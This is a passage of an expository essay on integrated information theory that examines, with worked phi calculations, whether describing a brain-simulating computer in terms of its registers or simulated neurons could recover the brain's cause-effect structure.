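# Whether coarse-graining a computer that simulates a brain could recover the brain's integrated information

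## What a brain simulation would have to reproduce

Integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of consciousness first proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi in 2004, identifies an experience with the cause-effect structure of a physical system, meaning the full set of causes and effects that the system's parts have within it and the way these overlap. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* gives the example of a digital camera. Its sensors record a picture, but no sensor affects any other, so the picture is information for whoever looks at it and not for the camera. Neurons, unlike these sensors, affect one another. According to IIT, this causal organisation determines whether a system is conscious, regardless of what the system is made of or what function it performs. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness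 and AI* therefore distinguishes IIT from computational functionalism, which holds that running the right computation is enough for consciousness, and from biological naturalism, which holds that only living matter can be conscious.

Suppose a conventional computer simulates a particular human brain. For each neuron, it stores a state and a rule for updating that state, which together make up a simulated neuron. The processor updates the simulated neurons one after another, and after every pass, the pattern of ons and offs in memory exactly matches the pattern the brain would have reached. The question is whether the computer is conscious, as the person with that brain is.

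IIT's proponents think a computer simulating a brain would not be conscious. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) compares small systems with a basic computer that simulates them, and concludes that a computer could reproduce our behaviour, possibly even by simulating our neurons, without reproducing our experience. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a computer would probably break down into many parts with little causal structure, whatever software it ran, but an artificial silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious in the same sense as we are. The objection is therefore to how computers are built rather than to silicon itself. Critics have challenged this verdict, which is the main target of *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

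One reply to the proponents uses IIT's own rules. The theory lets a system's units be as coarse as neurons, or coarser, so finding the structure of an experience does not require listing a brain's quarks. Similarly, a computer that looks nothing like a brain when described gate by gate might look much like one when described as a collection of simulated neurons. The reply therefore depends on whether the computer has the brain's causal structure at some level of description.

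Any answer depends on integrated information theory (IIT), which is disputed. In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling it pseudoscience. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Cogitate Consortium, 2025) then reported recordings from 256 people, made after supporters of IIT and of a leading rival had committed to their predictions. Some of IIT's predictions held up, but the sustained synchronisation it predicted within the back of the cortex did not appear, and some of the rival theory's important predictions also failed. The experiments neither established nor refuted IIT, and they did not test its rules about levels of description or about machines.

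### Cause-effect power and the transition table

According to IIT, to exist physically is to have cause-effect power, the capacity to "take and make a difference". An experimenter tests for this power by setting every unit of a system to a chosen state, letting the system run for one step and recording the state that follows. Repeating this many times for every possible starting state gives the transition probability matrix (TPM), a table of the probability of each next state after the system is set to each possible present state. The table has four rows for two on-off units and over a million for twenty, which is one reason nobody has such a table for a brain.

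Observing the system as it runs undisturbed is not enough to fill in the transition probability matrix (TPM), because the system may never visit most of its states on its own and the TPM needs a row for each one. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023), the standard statement of the current theory, the calculation takes only the TPM and the system's present state as inputs. Mass, charge and chemistry affect the result only through those inputs.

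The theory starts from features that it takes every experience to have and translates each into a requirement on cause-effect power, called a postulate. A conscious system must have causes and effects (existence), and have them within itself (intrinsicality). It must be in a particular state that picks out a specific cause and effect (information), and it must do so as a whole that does not reduce to separate parts (integration). It must have a definite border and units (exclusion). Its subsets must have their own causes and effects, which fit together into a structure (composition).

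This yields two different quantities, both commonly called "Phi". System integrated information, written φs, measures how far a system in its present state specifies its own cause and effect as a whole, beyond what its parts specify. It is used to determine which collections of units exist as one thing. Once a system has qualified, the analyst examines each subset of its units to calculate structure integrated information, written Φ. Each subset with an irreducible cause and effect inside the system contributes a distinction, and each overlap between the causes or effects of distinctions contributes a relation. Φ is the sum of the irreducibility of all these distinctions and relations. It stands for the quantity of consciousness, while their arrangement stands for what the experience is like.

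### What happens when a system is cut

One finds φs by cutting a system into parts and measuring how much cause-effect power is lost. The cut is a mathematical operation that replaces one part's influence on another with random noise. *Glossary of IIT Terms* (Grasso, Juel and colleagues, 2024) gives the simplest case, in which separating a system AB into A and B leaves its cause-effect power unaffected. AB is then reducible and was never one thing. *Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) includes such a pair in one of its examples. Each unit has a φs of 0.024 by itself, but the two are not connected, so the pair has a φs of exactly zero.

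Another of their examples has two units that do interact, and it is small enough to work through by hand. Each unit behaves roughly like a noisy AND gate, likely to come on only if both units are on now:

| State now | Chance that A is on next | Chance that B is on next |
|---|---|---|
| A off, B off | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A on, B off | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| A off, B on | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| A on, B on | 0.95 | 0.95 |

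Suppose both units are off. The next state that they most favour is both off again, with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.903. Now cut the connections in both directions, so that each unit receives a coin-flip in place of its neighbour's real state. A's chance of staying off becomes the average of 0.95 and 0.94, which is 0.945, and the chance that both stay off slips to about 0.893. The loss on the effect side is

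φe = p × log₂(p / p_cut) = 0.903 × log₂(0.903 / 0.893) ≈ 0.014.

The logarithm is the same on the cause side, but it is weighted by the probability that both units were off before, given that both are off now. That probability is only about 0.34, because three of the four earlier states lead to "both off" almost equally well, so the cause side comes to 0.005. IIT takes the smaller of the two figures, on the principle that nothing exists more than the least it exists. For the same reason, it evaluates a system by its weakest cut. To compare cuts, IIT divides the loss from each by the number of connections it could sever. One-way and two-way cuts tie here, and IIT breaks the tie by taking the larger loss. So φs is 0.005, the value Marshall and colleagues report.

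That is almost nothing, because the strong interaction between A and B is in the bottom row of the table, and when both units are off, changing one barely affects the other. A φs value describes a system in a particular state and depends on what would happen if someone changed that state.

### One set of units at one grain

Many overlapping sets of units can have φs above zero at once, and the theory's exclusion rule determines which of them count as conscious. Only a complex does, meaning a set of units with higher φs than every system that overlaps it, whether smaller, larger or partly shared. In a three-unit network that Albantakis and colleagues analyse, the complex is the pair of units A and B, with a φs of 0.17. A alone has 0.04, and all three units together have 0.13. Under the theory, the trio is integrated but does not count as even faintly conscious, and the third unit is only a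 background condition, part of the setting in which the pair operates.

The competition also takes place across grains. A description's grain is the scale of its units and updates. A unit might be a molecule, a neuron or a group of neurons, and an update might take microseconds or seconds. Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2022) calculated φs for small networks at a single grain for simplicity, but noted in *System Integrated Information* that the search should in principle cover the others.

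When the two AND-like units are treated as one coarse unit that is on only when A and B are both on, φs rises from 0.005 to 0.788. Part of that rise reflects a real gain in causal definiteness. The pair's other three states merge into "off", and "off now" points back to "off before" with probability 0.91, whereas the pair's state pointed back to its own earlier state with probability only 0.34. The rest comes from IIT's convention of counting all of a single unit's information as integrated, because the unit has no parts to cut. That convention cannot fully explain why coarse-graining raises φs. Marshall and colleagues also regrouped a four-unit network into two coarse units, which can be cut apart, and φs rose from 0.044 for the best fine-grained system to 1.004.

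A low φs among a computer's gates therefore does not settle the matter. If IIT's proponents treat neurons as units when they assess a brain, they cannot consistently refuse to consider units larger than transistors when they assess a machine. They can, and do, require a coarse unit to be integrated internally, so an analyst may not treat just any convenient set of gates as a neuron.

In *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025) revise the measure, arguing that a system must also provide itself with alternatives. They cap φs at −log₂ of the next state's probability on the effect side, with a matching term for the cause. The cap shrinks as the next state becomes more certain, so a fully deterministic system scores zero. The coarse AND-like unit stays off with probability 0.997, so its φs falls from 0.788 to about 0.004, which is now just under the 0.005 of the two fine-grained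 units. Mayner and colleagues recalculated the example with different amounts of noise and found that the coarse unit has the higher φs only when the basic chance of coming on, 0.05 in the table, exceeds 0.096.

Engineers design digital logic to be as deterministic as possible, so an ideal circuit described gate by gate scores zero on the revised measure, however it is wired. But this result again holds only for that grain, and the revision makes the choice of grain matter more. Mayner and colleagues expect coarse units often to have more indeterminism than their constituents, because one coarse state covers many fine ones and because fluctuations from outside the system enter over longer updates.

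### Three standards of success

"Recovering the brain's integrated information" could mean several things, and an argument that establishes a weak version can easily pass for a strong one. It helps to keep three standards apart:

1. Some macro description of the computer, one that uses coarse units, has φs above zero.
2. That description has higher φs than every system that overlaps it, at any grain, and so picks out a complex.
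3. Its cause-effect structure matches the simulated brain's.

Very simple systems can have a φs above zero. The AND-like pair does, and according to IIT, so does a single unit that noisily copies its own state. A computer could contain thousands of such systems without having anything like a mind. Requiring a φs above zero is still useful because it rules out any description whose φs is exactly zero.

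Picking out a complex is far harder. A system of simulated neurons shares its physical parts with a vast number of other candidates, including small groups of gates inside the memory, larger assemblies that include the processor, and systems defined by other coarse descriptions, whose units nobody would think of as neurons. To be a complex, it must have more integrated information than all of them. If it doesn't, the exclusion rule implies that it is not conscious at all, even if describing the computer as simulated neurons is accurate and useful to an engineer.

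Even a computer that contained a large complex might have an experience quite unlike the brain's, so matching the brain's cause-effect structure has to be a separate requirement. It is also the hardest one to check. In *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues want a measure of the distance between two cause-effect structures that ignores how the units are labelled, and they list it among the methods still to be developed. Large differences are easy to spot, for instance when one structure has many relations and the other a handful, but there is no agreed scale for small differences. Matching the brain neuron by neuron also assumes that neurons are the units at which the brain's own φs peaks. IIT leaves that open, and if the right units turned out to be synapses or clusters of neurons, a faithful simulation of neurons could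 reproduce the wrong structure.

One route would secure both a positive φs and a match with the brain. Marshall and colleagues point out in *Intrinsic units* that once the TPMs for a set of coarse units have been worked out, the rest of the calculation doesn't depend on what those units consist of. If a permissible description of the computer yielded the same cause and effect TPMs as the brain, with the units in the same state, φs and the whole cause-effect structure would also have to be the same. The only remaining requirement would be that the system have a higher φs than any overlapping system. This is the most precise form of the hope that coarse-graining could recover the brain's integrated information, and much depends on which descriptions are permissible.

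### Why matching behaviour is not enough

Under IIT, a computer does not meet any of these standards just by doing everything the brain does. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* notes, in setting out the theory it criticises, that a network whose signals run only forward can give the same responses to the same input as a network full of feedback. But in the forward-only network, later units have no influence on earlier ones, so a cut that removes influence in that direction changes nothing, and integration is zero.

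Even matching the internal states step for step is not enough, as two more pairs of units show. In the first pair, each unit flips its own state at every step. In the second, each unit takes the opposite of its neighbour's present state. If both pairs start with all units off, they alternate between all on and all off forever, and no recording of this activity could tell them apart. But if someone intervenes to set A on and B off in each pair, the self-flipping pair moves to A off and B on, while the other pair stays as it is. On the 2023 definition, the self-flipping pair has a φs of zero, since its units do not affect each other, and the other pair has a φs of 2. (The 2025 revision gives zero to both, because both are deterministic, but their TPMs still differ.) An identical sequence of states therefore does not guarantee a positive φs, a complex, or a match. The 117-unit computer in the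 work by IIT's proponents is a larger example. It runs through the states of the system it simulates, but as a whole it has a φs of zero.

Defenders of the simulated brain can fairly point out, however, that a simulation is more than a recording. If someone changes the stored state of one neuron in a working simulation, the neurons downstream of it respond on the next pass as real neurons would, whereas changing one frame in a film of neural states leaves the next frame the same. The simulation therefore has, in some form, the dependence that matters in IIT, which concerns what would happen if things were otherwise. But the stored values do not affect one another directly. Every influence between them passes through the program and the processor, so whether the dependence counts as the simulated neurons' own cause-effect power depends on what those physical parts do when someone intervenes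 on them.

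## Measuring a small computer gate by gate

IIT's proponents made a prediction about a simulated brain long before they had a measurement. In *Consciousness*, the neuroscientists Tononi and Koch (2014) imagined a computer whose software models a human brain down to its synapses. They argued that an analyst should study the physical machine rather than the software, taking its transistors as the elements, working out what each can cause, and finding the scale at which integrated information peaks. They did not carry out that analysis, but wrote that they "suspect" the machine would break down into many tiny complexes, each with little integrated information, at the very fast scale of the computer's clock.

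They attributed this to the small fan-in and fan-out of digital circuits. Fan-in is the number of signals a gate takes in, and fan-out is the number of other gates it feeds. A typical logic gate takes in two to four signals, whereas a neuron in the cortex takes in thousands. In IIT, a system's integrated information depends on its weakest cut, and when each gate affects only a few others, an analyst can probably divide the circuit somewhere and lose very little.

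A toy example in the same paper shows how a connected system can still break up into separate complexes. Five small groups of units influence one another, but the whole has a Φ of 0.03 and each group by itself has 0.19, so each group counts as a complex rather than the whole. (The 2014 version of the theory used a single quantity where the current version uses both φs and Φ.) Tononi and Koch expected a computer to break up in the same way, into many complexes.

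The paper's abstract drops the hedge "suspect" and lists the machine's near-total lack of experience among IIT's implications. The paper also puts the brain's peak at a coarse grain, probably neurons over about a tenth of a second, and the computer's at a very fine one, without calculating either. Seven years later, *What we are is more than what we do* still described the break-up only as likely.

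### From coin counters to a computer

The prediction lacked a worked case until 2023, when Albantakis and colleagues supplied a small one with three deterministic systems that all count coins. Each has three on-off units, and its eight states match those of the others, so the systems are interchangeable as coin counters. But their wiring and their complexes differ. In one system, unit A sends output to B and C but receives none from them. That system has a φs of zero and splits into two small complexes.

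Each coin counter is wired to do one job, whereas a computer can do many jobs with the same wiring. In their analysis, published in December 2024 and revised in March 2025, Findlay and colleagues therefore examined a basic stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in memory as data.

The computer simulates a target of four logic gates, P, Q, R and S, which affect one another directly. Four on-off units have sixteen possible states, and since these gates follow fixed rules, a list of sixteen lines, each giving the state that comes next, describes the target completely. The computer that simulates it has 117 units. Marshall and colleagues, four of the same authors, describe its parts in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*:

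- Four data registers, P′, Q′, R′ and S′, hold the target's present state.
- The program and instruction registers hold the target's transition table.
- A multiplexer, which is a switch that selects one of several stored values, combines the present state with the table to get the next state.
- Buffer units hold the result until it is needed.
- A clock and a set of frequency dividers, which turn the clock's beat into slower ones, control the timing.

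A multiplexer can imitate any gate. Suppose memory holds the four values off, off, off, on, and two input signals determine which of the four the multiplexer passes along. The output is on only when both inputs are on, so the multiplexer behaves as an AND gate. Changing the stored values to off, on, on, on makes it behave as an OR gate without moving any wires. The rule that relates one gate to another is a physical connection in PQRS but a pattern of stored bits in the computer.

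Suppose a step of the simulation begins with P and R on and Q and S off. The data registers hold on, off, on, off, and the multiplexer uses those values to select the matching entries in the stored table. The buffers hold the results until they are all ready, because the target's four gates change at once. If P′ took its new value early, any look-up still under way would mix the new state with the old one. The clock then lets the data registers take in the buffered values, and the next step begins.

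These steps take eight updates of the computer's gates for each update of PQRS. The simulated state stays the same during those eight updates, so reading the four data registers at every eighth update gives the target's exact sequence of states for as long as both systems run.

### One complex and twenty-four fragments

The two systems match in function, but the calculation gives very different results for them:

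| | PQRS | The computer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Updates per step of the target | 1 | 8 |
| φs of the whole | Above zero | 0 |
| Complexes | 1 | 24 |
| Φ of each complex | High for its size | At most 6 |

Nobody could have computed the right-hand column by brute force. A system of 117 on-off units has 2¹¹⁷ states, about 1.7 × 10³⁵, and almost exactly as many subsets that might be complexes. Checking every subset would take about five quadrillion years at a trillion per second. According to Marshall and colleagues, the computer's structure allows shortcuts that make the job manageable.

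One shortcut is that φs is zero whenever some part of a candidate system affects the rest but is not affected by it, as in forward-only networks. An ordinary clock is such a part, because it sets the timing of the registers and they have no influence on it. Any candidate set that contains both the clock and the registers it drives therefore has a φs of zero, including the set of all 117 units.

For the same reason, the zero for the whole computer is not very informative by itself, since a single one-way part is enough to produce it, whatever the rest of the circuit is like. The absence of any large complex among the parts is more informative. To find the complexes, the analyst picks out the set of units with the highest φs, sets it aside, and repeats the search among the remaining units until none are left. Complexes cannot overlap, so the 24 complexes in this 117-unit machine average fewer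 than five units each.

Such small systems can have only limited structure. IIT allows at most one distinction for each subset of units and counts a relation for every set of distinctions that overlap. A two-unit system has three subsets, so it can have at most three distinctions and seven relations. PQRS has fifteen subsets, so it can have up to fifteen distinctions and 32,767 relations. A complex can fall well short of its limit, and the computer's complexes have few distinctions or relations. Their Φ values also don't add up to a value for the whole computer, because under IIT the 24 complexes are separate entities.

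The data registers don't form a larger complex, even though they feed the multiplexer, which feeds the buffers, which feed the registers again. At this grain, IIT measures how a set of units affects itself in one update, with everything outside the set fixed in its present state. If the clock is currently keeping the registers closed, each register holds its value whatever the buffers contain. This breaks the loop at the registers, and a register that only preserves its own state can be a tiny system by itself. *Only what exists can cause* (2022), an essay on free will by several of IIT's proponents, is consistent with this and lists the memory registers and the clock among the parts with a φs above zero.

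The clock periodically opens the registers, so measuring the computer in a single state would not establish the result. Marshall and colleagues report that the break-up holds across the computer's states.

The result agrees with the 2014 prediction but gives less support to the reasoning behind it. PQRS is also made of logic gates, each with at most four inputs from within the system, and it forms one complex. This shows that small fan-in does not prevent integration, though a four-gate system is too small to show whether small fan-in would limit integration in a much larger one. Marshall and colleagues instead emphasise bottlenecks, central components through which all influence has to pass. In the 117-unit computer, P′ can affect S′ only through the multiplexer.

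In an endnote, Tononi and Koch had already considered the extreme case of a Turing machine, which does all its work with one head that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. They placed the machine's causal power in the head. The two explanations have different implications for other hardware. If fan-in were the obstacle, it would affect anything built from ordinary gates, but if bottlenecks are, a different arrangement of the same gates might avoid them.

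The contrast between PQRS and the computer holds under the 2023 definition of φs. Under the 2025 revision by Mayner and colleagues, both score zero at the level of gates because both are deterministic. To restore the contrast under the revision, one would have to add noise to the gates and recalculate. Marshall and colleagues propose a comparison of this kind for a target and a brain-like computer.

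### A second program

The analysis includes a second four-unit target, WXYZ, to test whether the computer would have a richer structure if it ran something other than PQRS. WXYZ follows Rule 110, which applies to a row of on-off cells. Each cell's next state depends only on its own current state and those of its two immediate neighbours. A cell is on at the next step if it or its right-hand neighbour is on now, unless it and both neighbours are on.

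The same computer can simulate WXYZ if a different table is loaded into it. The cause-effect structure of WXYZ differs substantially from that of PQRS, but Marshall and colleagues report that the computer's complexes are simple and much alike under both programs. They call the overall pattern a double dissociation because the computer's structure differs from that of PQRS even when the two perform the same function, and it barely changes when the computer switches to simulating WXYZ.

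The second half of that pattern had to be calculated, because a different program could have produced different complexes. A new program changes the states of some of the computer's units but not the wiring, so the transition table for all 117 units stays the same. But φs depends on a system's state as well as its table. When the system being assessed is only part of the computer, the stored program is in the background and helps determine how that part behaves.

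This pattern is based on only two programs. Four deterministic on-off units have 16¹⁶ possible transition tables, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, which is too many to check one by one. *Only what exists can cause* nevertheless makes the stronger claim that the structures would be the same whatever system the computer simulated. That is easy to accept for the clock, since the program has no effect on it. For the parts that handle data, the claim is a generalisation from the computer's design, and Marshall and colleagues' phrase "qualitatively similar" is closer to what the two cases show.

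### From 117 gates to a brain

Marshall and colleagues argue that their result doesn't depend on size, even though PQRS has four gates and a brain has tens of billions of neurons. They write that one can in principle enlarge the computer's design until it simulates any target to any precision, and that the features that break it up will persist at every scale. *Only what exists can cause* makes the same claim in a note, leaving aside quantum computers and fully brain-like ones.

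Rule 110 supports the part of this argument about what an enlarged computer could do. An endless row of cells that follow the rule can carry out any computation, given a suitable starting pattern. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) sets out the chain of intermediate machines in the proof, including tag systems, which rewrite a string of symbols according to fixed rules. WXYZ cannot do this with only four cells and sixteen states. But if larger and larger versions of the computer can simulate longer and longer rows, the design can carry out any computation, and critics cannot fairly accuse IIT's proponents of testing a machine too limited to think.

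The design can grow to simulate any finite deterministic system, because the transition table of such a system is a finite list, and an engineer can always add registers and a wider multiplexer to hold and read a longer list. By the definition of φs, the whole machine will score zero at any size, as long as it keeps at least one part, such as the clock, that influences the rest but is not influenced by it.

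Neither point limits the size of the complexes inside the machine, and the argument depends on such a limit. The computed evidence for one is a single circuit running two programs. Marshall and colleagues say the fragments stay small because of the architecture, but they do not derive a bound. The extrapolation is reasonable because a larger version needs more parts of the same kinds, and if each new register brings its own small complex, the number of complexes will rise while their size stays the same. But this assumes that engineers would enlarge the machine in this way. Any new feedback loops they added would need their own analysis.

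The extrapolation also has to cover a different kind of computer, because the table would become impossibly large long before the simulated system was the size of a brain. Four units need a table of sixteen lines, twenty need more than a million, and three hundred need more lines than there are atoms in the observable universe. Giving each neuron its own table would not help, since a neuron with a thousand on-off inputs would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ lines. Programs that simulate neurons instead calculate the next state by arithmetic, on processors with circuits for adding and multiplying. Those circuits may well break up in the same way, since they also pass data through shared channels, but the 117-unit computer does not contain them.

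The analysis by Findlay and colleagues shows that, under the 2023 definition, a computer can simulate a small integrated system exactly and have no complex resembling it among its gates. The claim that every conventional computer would break up in this way, whatever it simulated, is still a prediction, though it has better support than it had in 2014.

### The limits of a gate-level result

All of these figures describe the computer at one grain, with single gates as units and single updates as steps. At this grain, the simulated neurons can hardly affect one another, because a change in P′ takes several updates to travel through the multiplexer and the buffers to S′. Over the full eight updates, however, changing P′ changes S′ whenever changing P would change S in the target. In *Intrinsic units*, Marshall and colleagues require an analyst to use whichever grain gives the highest φs, so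 a higher score at a coarser grain could still replace the low scores among the gates.

Under an earlier version of the rules, given in *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (2016), grouping fine-grained elements into larger units cannot make a non-integrated set integrated, because the cuts still run between the elements themselves. If that rule holds, the zero for the 117 units rules out any coarse system that includes the whole machine. It does not rule out a system that includes only the data registers, the multiplexer and the buffers, and leaves the clock and the program in the background. That loop is not a complex at the level of gates, but a set can fail to be a complex and still have a φs above zero. Marshall and colleagues report that the computer also fails to reproduce the structure of PQRS at coarser grains, but they base this on a separate analysis of which coarse units the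 theory allows.

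## Describing the computer in terms of simulated neurons

To recover the structure of PQRS, a critic of IIT has to turn the registers' influence on one another over eight updates into a description of the computer, one with its own units, time step and transition table.

Marshall and colleagues set out in *Intrinsic units* how to build such a description. For each macro unit, the analyst chooses:

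- the constituents, which are micro units or smaller macro units
- the number of updates over which to read them
- a mapping that turns every possible sequence of the constituents' states into "on" or "off"
- any background units that carry the macro unit's effects to the rest of the system

A macro unit has exactly two states, like a micro unit. If it had ten, it would need an internal mechanism to distinguish them, and cuts between macro units would never test that mechanism. The description would then be credited with causal power that belongs to a finer grain.

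The mapping leaves the most room for choice. For n constituents read over t updates, there are 2^(2^(nt)) − 2 possible mappings, excluding the two that make the unit always on or always off. Two constituents read once allow 14 mappings, and a single constituent read over eight updates allows about 10⁷⁷. Under IIT, the analyst must use the mapping that gives the system the highest φs.

To fill in the transition table, an experimenter has to set a macro unit to "on" or "off". They do this by putting its constituents through each of the fine-grained sequences that count as that state, equally often, and averaging the results.

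### Averaging and black-boxing

In coarse-graining in the narrow sense, a macro unit's state depends only on how many of its constituents are on. Six of the 14 mappings for two constituents are of this kind, including "on only if both are on". In black-boxing, a macro unit's state depends on the state of an output element, and the other constituents matter only through their effect on that element. Four of the 14 mappings are of this kind, since either constituent can be the output and either of its states can count as "on". The remaining four mix the two approaches.

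Marshall and colleagues give an example of each. Their coarse-graining example has four units, A, B, C and D, all off. A unit's chance of coming on is 0.05. It rises by 0.01 if the unit is already on, by 0.1 if its partner is on (A and B are partners, and so are C and D), and by 0.8 if both members of the opposite pair are on. Among the fine-grained systems, the two pairs have the highest φs, at 0.044 each, compared with 0.020 for all four units together.

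Now let one macro unit, α, be on only when A and B are both on, and let β do the same for C and D. Averaging over the fine-grained states gives α a 0.7% chance of coming on when both macro units are off, and a 79% chance when β is on. If both are off, cutting the connections lowers each one's chance of staying off from 0.993 to 0.604. "Both off now" points back to "both off before" with probability 0.699, and the cause side sets the result:

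φs = 0.699 × log₂(0.993² / 0.604²) ≈ 1.004.

As with the AND-like pair, merging states makes causes and effects more definite.

The black-boxing example has eight units, all on, in two mirror-image halves. In the left half, A and B noisily copy G, a unit in the right half. C turns on if A or B is on, so a signal from G takes two updates to reach C. D responds to A, B and C and weakly influences A and B. Marshall and colleagues treat each half as a macro unit over two updates, with its state given by its output, C or G. Counting how many of the half's four units are on would mix D's activity with the signal that passes between the halves. With states defined by the outputs, the two macro units behave roughly as if each copied the other, and φs rises from 0.135, the highest value for any fine-grained system, to 1.118.

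In neither example did they check every possible mapping, so 1.004 and 1.118 are the least that these networks can reach.

Black-boxing is the natural choice for a computer because its parts differ from one another. *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* recommends averaging when the constituents are of roughly the same kind and their inputs and outputs are interchangeable, but warns that averaging may blur causal power in electronic systems. The number of gates that are on across a register, a multiplexer and a clock has no bearing on what the computer does next. Engineers already black-box circuits when they treat several NOR gates, which a signal takes a few steps to pass through, as a single gate of another type.

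The same paper tests this on 55 NOR gates arranged in five groups of eleven. Each group's output, read every fourth update, is the majority value of its three inputs. On the older measure the paper uses, Φ is 0.453 for the individual gates and 2.333 for the five majority units. An intermediate description in terms of AND and OR units scores only 0.080, and the vast majority of groupings score zero. In many of these, there is no single time step over which all the units affect one another. A coarser description therefore scores higher only if its grouping and timing suit the circuit.

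*A macro agent and its actions* (Albantakis, Massari and colleagues, 2020) also treats a digital controller in this way. The controller has 72 logic gates and controls a small simulated agent that catches falling blocks of some sizes and avoids others. Apart from two sensors, the gates form five black boxes of 10 to 17 gates each. The paper defines each box's state by its output at every fourth update, ignores everything inside the box, and works out the macro cause-effect structure from the macro table alone. Φ is higher for the macro system than for the gates.

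But each black box in that agent has its own gates and sends its output directly to the boxes it affects, whereas the registers in the 117-unit computer share a multiplexer.

### The registers as a copy of PQRS

Marshall and colleagues call it "natural" to treat a computer's registers and processing units as black boxes. A critic can follow them and make the four data registers, P′, Q′, R′ and S′, into macro units. Each macro unit has one constituent, the unit that stores its bit, and spans eight updates. It counts as on if the bit is on at the eighth update. The program, which still holds the table for PQRS, stays in the background with the multiplexer, the buffers and the clock.

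This description works only if the background elements can change state. *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* holds ungrouped elements fixed in their present states, so a multiplexer among them could not carry anything from one register to another. *Intrinsic units* instead starts the background in its present state and lets it change from there, so it can pass effects between macro units. The program stays fixed under either rule because the computer does not rewrite it during the simulation.

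To obtain the macro table, an experimenter would:

1. wait for the start of a cycle and set the four registers to one of their 16 states
2. let the computer run for eight updates
3. record the new states of the registers
4. repeat for the other 15 states

The computer is designed so that, for each setting, the registers end up in the state that PQRS would enter next. This is true even of settings that the simulation would never have reached by itself. The resulting transition table is therefore identical to that of PQRS.

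Systems with the same cause and effect TPMs and the same present state must have the same φs and cause-effect structure. The registers' effect TPM is the table just described. Their cause TPM is the same table, provided that eight updates ago the program was the same and the clock was at the same point in its cycle, as in normal running. So if IIT permits this description, the four registers have the same φs and cause-effect structure as PQRS, and the only open question is whether they are also a complex.

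The description also changes with the software. If an engineer loads the table for WXYZ, the same experiment on the same registers gives the transition table of WXYZ. Findlay and colleagues found that the computer's gate-level complexes stay much the same whatever it simulates, but that finding does not apply to the registers described this way.

The argument does not depend on having only four registers. If a computer exactly simulates a billion on-off neurons that follow fixed rules, and stores each neuron's state in its own memory cell, then the cells, read once per pass, have the same transition table as the neurons. This is the strongest case for recovery because it offers an experiment whose result is known in advance, instead of a vague appeal to "the right level of description".

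The argument needs amending for neurons that behave randomly. Simulations usually get their randomness from a pseudo-random generator, a program that turns a stored number, the seed, into a sequence that looks random. The seed is a background unit with a definite present state, so fixing it makes the next state of every simulated neuron certain. The simulated neurons' effect TPM would therefore contain only zeros and ones, while the real neurons' TPM would contain probabilities in between. The computer would need a physical source of noise to match the real neurons' TPM.

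IIT's proponents reject the recovery because they think IIT does not allow anyone to describe the computer in terms of its registers, though they do not dispute the table. Marshall and colleagues object that the computer's intrinsic units, those IIT would accept as parts of a complex, do not correspond to the function it performs, and that its bottlenecks prevent a complex with high Φ. Albantakis and colleagues similarly hold that simulated neurons do not meet a requirement for counting as units.

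### A machine with two simulated neurons

An argument about units is hard to follow through 117 gates, so this section uses a much smaller machine, invented here for illustration, with the same basic arrangement. It simulates two neurons, X and Y. At each step, each neuron takes on the other's current state with probability 0.95 and the opposite state with probability 0.05.

The machine has six on-off units:

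- Two memory cells, X′ and Y′, hold the neurons' present states.
- One shared gate reads a cell and outputs a copy of it that is correct with probability 0.95.
- One buffer holds a result until the machine needs it.
- Two units form a phase counter, which counts from one to four and starts again.

The noise is physical and occurs only in the gate, which makes its errors independently each time it reads a cell. A simulated step takes four updates:

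1. The gate reads Y′ and produces X's next state.
2. The buffer stores that result.
3. The gate reads X′, which still holds its old value, and produces Y's next state.
4. X′ takes the value in the buffer, and Y′ takes the value at the gate.

This machine uses one circuit in turn for several simulated neurons, which is called time-multiplexing. Like the 117-unit computer, it therefore needs a buffer to keep old and new states from mixing.

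An experimenter who sets the two cells at the start of a cycle and reads them four updates later gets this table:

| State now | Chance that X is on next | Chance that Y is on next |
|---|---|---|
| X off, Y off | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| X on, Y off | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| X off, Y on | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| X on, Y on | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Two real neurons that copied each other directly with the same reliability would have the same table. When both are off, they stay off with probability 0.95², or 0.9025. Cutting the connections reduces this to 0.25, so on the 2023 definition φs is 0.9025 × log₂(0.9025 / 0.25), or about 1.67. The cause side gives the same figure. Under the 2025 revision, φs is at most about 0.15 because the next state is nearly certain, but it is not zero because the gate is noisy. On either measure, the two cells have the same φs as the directly connected pair if IIT accepts them as units.

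### The choices a critic has to defend

A critic makes several choices in recovering the brain's transition table, and IIT's proponents can challenge each of them. Even Kanai and Ma (2026), who argue in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* that a simulation could be conscious if it realises the right causal organisation, set limits on such choices. They require the correspondence between computer and brain to hold under interventions and across the whole range of states, not just along one recorded run. They also require the grouped states to affect how the machine behaves, rather than being only an observer's code.

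The first condition rules out some arbitrary labelings. For example, an observer could label the ticks of an ordinary clock to match one run of PQRS, but the labels would not cover states that the run never visits. The registers clearly meet this condition, since the experimenter sets them to all 16 states. It is less clear whether they meet the second.

A simulated neuron's state may be stored in several places at once. A copy that only drives a display is easy to exclude, because changing it doesn't affect what the neurons do next. The buffer is harder to exclude, because between the second and fourth updates of the two-neuron machine it holds the value that will become X's state, and changing it then does affect what happens next. The critic has to explain why the macro unit consists of the memory cell alone rather than the cell together with the buffer or the shared gate.

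The two-neuron table is correct only for an experiment that begins at the start of a cycle. Suppose someone sets the cells one update later, when the gate has already read Y′. The new value of Y′ comes too late to affect X's next state, although X′ can still affect Y's. Over the next four updates, influence runs only from X to Y, so the pair's φs is zero. The same is true if the cells are set another update later. If they are set after the third update, neither new value has any effect, because the machine is about to overwrite both cells.

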